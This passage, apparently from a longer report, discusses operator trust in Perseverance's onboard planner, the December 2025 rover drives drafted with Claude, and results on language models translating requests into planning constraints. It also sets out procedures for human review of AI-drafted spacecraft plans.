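Early starts bothered experienced operators because heating the rover at a colder hour looked wasteful. Hazelrig and colleagues worried that people would go back to the old system if the rover's behaviour seemed too strange, so they taught users to expect early starts.

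Some operators went further and took advantage of how the planner scheduled activities. On sols 1002 and 1226, they ended a drive by turning the rover so that the next morning's sunlight would warm its drive motors. The motors would then need less heating, so the planner could start the next drive earlier. This is better evidence of well-founded trust than a statement of confidence, because the operators had to predict correctly what the planner would do.

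People still found unfamiliar failures the hardest to accept. When a timed sequence went wrong, those with experience could often recognise a simple command error and knew how to recover. Hazelrig and colleagues describe a "sense of helplessness" when the planner failed, which people tolerated only because the system brought such large benefits. Trust that depends on those benefits is fragile, because if they shrank as the rover aged, people might find the same failures much less acceptable even if the planner were just as reliable.

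### Measuring trust and the planner's effect

Nearly all the evidence for the rollout's success comes from JPL, and much of it from people who built or tested the system. Waldram worked on testing the planner and later led the Simple Planner project. Verma and colleagues write from the robotic operations team, which uses the planner, but one of them was also the planner's flight systems engineer. These people know the system best and report many of its problems, but they also had good reason to want it to succeed, and they chose which figures to publish.

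Researchers outside the project do not appear to have published a study of operators' trust in the planner. Chan and colleagues interviewed Mars operators before the rollout about how teams agree on plans. The experiments Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed can help identify what to look for, but most participants in such experiments do not work with one machine for years or have a team of colleagues checking their work.

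The mission decides whether to keep using the onboard planner, so continued use is weak evidence of what each operator thinks of it. A science planner who distrusts it cannot choose a master sequence for the day instead, but can leave it less freedom by using narrow windows, pins and extra dependencies. Plan files record all of these, so the mission could measure whether people gave the onboard planner more freedom over time, after allowing for observations that need an exact time.

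Separating the planner's effect from that of other changes is harder. New flight software in August 2025 included changes to help the rover drive itself over harder ground, although some of these had to wait for further tests. The January 2025 wildfires near JPL stopped operations for 12 days, and the robotic operations team shrank throughout that year. On 19 June 2025 the rover set a one-sol record of 411.7 metres. Maimone and colleagues credit operators who made sure the drive could start as soon as the motors were warm and continue late without the Sun blinding the cameras. The planner makes an early start easier, but the record also depended on the terrain, the self-driving software and careful work by people.

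Verma and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to work out accurately what the rover would have done without the planner, because one saved sol changes every plan after it. Engineers could still get a fair estimate of the time and energy saved in a single day by simulating that day's plan with and without the planner, from the same starting conditions.

The team could test the calibration of operators' trust directly and with little effort. Before uplink, operators would estimate how likely each activity was to run, and the team would compare those estimates with the returned data. At 18 activities per sol, a month would provide more than 500 forecasts. If activities rated at 90% ran about 90% of the time, operators' trust would be well calibrated on average. The team would then need to check forecasts for cold sols, low batteries and new kinds of activity separately, because a month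 of easy forecasts could hide serious overconfidence in the few difficult ones.

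## Checking plans drafted by generative AI

Some operators now have a language model draft part of a plan, such as a rover's route or the constraints on an observation. A language model generates text, including computer code, in response to instructions, and a vision-language model can also take images as input. Space missions have mostly tried drafting plans this way on the ground, so people can still correct a draft before uplink. But they have more to check than when Copilot builds a schedule within constraints that people entered, because a language model may write the constraints itself and get them wrong.

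### Two drives that Claude helped to plan

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes drafted with Claude, a family of AI models from Anthropic. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the models used high-resolution images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. They then generated a continuous path with waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. The rover's human drivers normally choose the waypoints and place them no more than 100 metres apart.

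Engineers ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables before uplink. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

JPL describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", but other accounts show that people contributed a good deal. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, revised its waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language. The drivers then made minor changes. They split the route more precisely than Claude had at one narrow corridor, where ground-level pictures gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side.

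A map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that the drivers also set the first stretch on 10 December, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead. The map also marks "keep-in zones", which the rover had to stay inside as its self-driving software chose a path between waypoints.

JPL says Claude had the same imagery and data that human planners use, but Anthropic says Claude had not seen the images taken from the ground. The drivers could improve the route at the corridor because they had those images. If they had looked only at the orbital images, they might have agreed with Claude's draft. A simulation could miss the same problem if its terrain model came from the orbital images.

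People also misjudge ground from pictures. Maimone and colleagues report that Perseverance's team expected an easy climb at Summerland Trail because the slope was moderate and the surface looked harmless. The ground was much looser than it looked, and many drives stopped with faults. A model could make the same mistake, and an experienced reviewer might approve the resulting plan.

### What two drives can show

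The drives show that Claude could draft routes the drivers were willing to use after small corrections, and that the team could run those drafts through its usual simulation. Two successful drives are little evidence of reliability, because even if 78% of such drives failed, two in a row would succeed about 5% of the time.

The 456 metres were also only about 1% of the 42.3 kilometres of driving that the team had commanded by then. The rover had driven over 90% of that distance autonomously, so its self-driving software may have compensated for any badly placed waypoints.

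The team could learn more, without using any time on Mars, by having a model draft routes for a few hundred past drives using only the data available before each one. The team could then compare those routes with the drivers' routes and the ground the rover encountered. Summerland Trail would be a good test case.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that JPL's engineers expect the model to halve the time it takes to plan a route. The estimate covers only part of a planning shift. In October 2026, *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) described the team as still exploring route proposals from generative AI, so the drives had apparently not yet led to routine use.

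### Turning requests into goals and constraints

Language models can now plan well on their own. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new planning problems and checked every answer with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. Each problem came with a formally stated goal, so the validator could confirm that a plan reached it, but the study didn't need to check whether the goal was the right one.

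*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of that earlier step for spacecraft. In it, one spacecraft approaches and inspects another. An operator might ask the first to approach slowly, circle the target for two orbits and then withdraw, without saying how long each phase should last. A language model fills in only what the operator specified and leaves the rest blank. Conventional software then completes the blanks and calculates a safe trajectory.

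The researchers wrote 300 correct specifications and then generated a command from each one, so they knew the correct translation of every command. They used 100 commands to develop the instructions for the models and kept the other 200 for testing. Half of the test commands used a terse radio style absent from the first 100. The table gives the share of commands that each system translated with no errors or omissions.

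| System | Familiar style | Terse radio style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, a large model | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | 78% | 70% |
| Ministral3-8B, a small model | 70% | 71% |
| Hand-written rules, no language model | 92% | 57% |

When the researchers gave the large model only the command and the physical situation, without the surrounding structure, it rarely produced a trajectory that matched the request, and it often reached its output limit without answering.

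A success rate of 98% per request is too low for a team to skip the review. If a model separately translated each of the roughly 18 activities in a typical Perseverance sol with the same accuracy, about 30% of one-sol plans would contain at least one mistake. Real requests could be harder than the test commands, which Takubo and colleagues generated from templates and limited to manoeuvres that the system supported.

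The results also show that a valid trajectory is weak evidence of a correct translation. With the hand-written rules, 85% of the terse commands led to a valid trajectory, but only 60% led to one that did what the command asked, so for about a quarter of the commands the spacecraft would have flown safely but done the wrong thing.

Research outside spaceflight has found similar problems. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested how well six models translated video game testers' informally written goals into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The models were right 92% to 96% of the time. Silveira and Martins (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, found that a translation can be valid and solvable but misstate the goal or the starting conditions. They used software to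 find and repair errors. Spacecraft plans depend heavily on time and quantities, which a version of the language called PDDL 2.1 can handle. On problems in that version, the repairs made more translations usable, but matching the intended problem remained difficult.

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems and found that rewording a problem without changing its meaning could change whether a model's schedule met the constraints.

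A team can limit the damage from a model's mistakes by giving it a narrower job. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' *Large Language Model-Assisted Adaptive Heuristic Search for Agile Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling* (2026), a model writes and refines the rule for choosing which images to try to schedule first, and a conventional procedure enforces the satellite's constraints. A bad rule could still waste observing time, but the procedure would keep the schedule within the constraints it enforces. In six simulated scenarios, this method produced schedules worth 4.3% to 9.6% more than those from the best competing method.

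### A valid constraint with the wrong meaning

Suppose a scientist asks for a 40-minute film of clouds after a drive and wants it to finish by 17:00, when the Sun will enter the camera's view. A language model drafts this constraint:

*Film: start after the drive; latest start 17:00.*

It should have written "latest end 17:00". The drive should finish at 15:00, and the planner will start the film as early as it can.

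| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Passes, because "latest start" is a real field and 17:00 is a valid time |
| Scheduling | Passes, with the film from 15:00 to 15:40 |
| Simulation of the expected day | Passes, with the same times |
| Simulation with the drive ending at 16:30 | The film runs from 16:30 to 17:10, with the Sun in view for the last ten minutes |
| Scientist reads the constraint in plain words | "Start by 17:00" does not match "finish by 17:00" |

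The first three checks would give the same results if the constraint were correct, so they cannot detect the mistake. A reviewer who saw all three pass might still feel reassured.

### A procedure for checking drafts

These results suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. **Restate the request.** Before seeing the draft, the person who made the request lists what must happen, what must not, and what the software may decide. A simple program then turns the draft's constraints back into sentences for that person to compare with the list. The program should use fixed wording, because a language model might smooth over the error.
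2. **Validate the formal output.** Software checks the format, the activity names and the flight rules. Takubo and colleagues sent such errors back to Qwen3.5-9B for correction, which raised its score on the development commands from 75% to 88%. The other 12% still did not match the request exactly.
3. **Simulate it.** The team runs the expected day and at least one day that pushes each new constraint to its limit, such as the late drive in the example.
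4. **Compare it with another plan.** A person who hasn't seen the draft, or a conventional program, plans the same work. Reviewers then concentrate on the differences. For a rover's route, they can draw both paths on one map and look at any ripples or steep slopes that only one of them crosses.
5. **Record the edits.** The team saves the draft, its inputs, the model version, each change and the reason for it. If drivers keep correcting routes near sand ripples, engineers know what to fix and reviewers know where to look.

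The first two steps are quick enough to do every time. The fourth takes up much of the time the draft was meant to save, so a team might do it only for risky plans and a random sample of the others. A quicker check is to give the model the same request in different words and compare the two drafts. If they conflict, at least one is probably wrong, but even if they match, both could contain the same mistake.

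### Why a model's reasons are weaker evidence than a rerun

A driver might ask the model why it placed a waypoint west of a ripple and be told that the sand in the ripple looked soft. The model generates that answer as new text, much as it generated the route. The answer is likely to sound plausible but may not describe the computation that produced the waypoint. The model may have copied a pattern from past routes and would have chosen the same place without the ripple. Reasons that a model writes before the route can influence the route, but they may still leave out what mattered most.

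When engineers rerun Perseverance's scheduler, the trace lists the steps that produced the schedule. A language model may draft a different route each time, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Even if engineers remove the randomness and get the same route again, the steps that produced it are billions of calculations that people cannot read as reasons.

The drive on 10 December used both kinds of software. NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths that the rover's self-driving software considered from moment to moment. Drivers use this record to understand why the software chose one path over the others. A written explanation from Claude would not give them an equivalent record of how it chose the waypoints.

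Drivers can test the model's stated reason for a waypoint by changing the input. If they remove the ripple from the map and the model still puts the waypoint in the same place over several runs, the ripple probably wasn't the reason. They don't need to know the real reason to approve a route, since they can check the slope and the sand directly. It matters more when they decide how closely to check the next draft.

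### Models on the spacecraft

Engineers have also begun to run these models in orbit. On 16 April 2026, the system described in *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) ran Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 entirely on a satellite. The model classified and described new pictures of Earth, and operators could change what it looked for by sending a request in plain English. In tests on the ground, it classified 88% of 7,960 images correctly. ScienceAlert reports that the team had made only two live captures in orbit and had not tested prompts designed to mislead the model.

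NAVI-Orbital interprets images and does not schedule the satellite's activities, but it still changes what people must check. Previously, operators who wanted a satellite to recognise something new had to revalidate its software. Now they can send a new prompt, which needs its own test, for example on stored images with known contents. Loft Orbital, which developed the system with JPL, wants satellites to report only when they find what an operator asked for, so if the model missed an oil spill, the operator would receive no report to question.

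Boeing has a prototype that would use a small onboard model to write plain-language summaries and alerts for operators. Operators would need access to the telemetry behind each summary, because even a fluent summary can omit an important reading.

### Time saved and attention lost

Faster drafting is attractive to a team as short-staffed as Perseverance's. But after months of approving good drafts, a reviewer may start to read them less carefully, just as people come to over-rely on other automation that usually works.

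Better models would not necessarily make up for this. Suppose one draft in 50 contains a serious mistake and reviewers catch 95% of those mistakes. One in every 1,000 drafts then gets through with a serious mistake. If the model becomes four times as reliable, with a serious mistake in only one draft in 200, but reviewers now catch only 70% of them, the rate rises to 1.5 in 1,000.

The number of edits would not reveal the problem, because a good draft and a poorly reviewed one can both have few edits. To check how closely reviewers read, a team could occasionally plant a mistake in a draft and see whether they find it. Before uplink, the team would have to remove any planted mistakes that the reviewers missed.

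Longer drives would make the review harder. JPL hopes that generative AI will help rovers make drives of a kilometre or more with less work for operators. Much of such a route could lie beyond what the rover's cameras can see clearly, so drivers would have to judge it from the same orbital images the model used, without the extra information that helped them at the sand ripples.

Anthropic also lists less time spent on training as a benefit. But less training could leave drivers worse at recognising bad routes, a skill they learn partly by planning routes themselves. A mission could have them plan one drive in ten by hand before they see the model's draft. This would keep them in practice and let the team regularly compare their routes with the model's.
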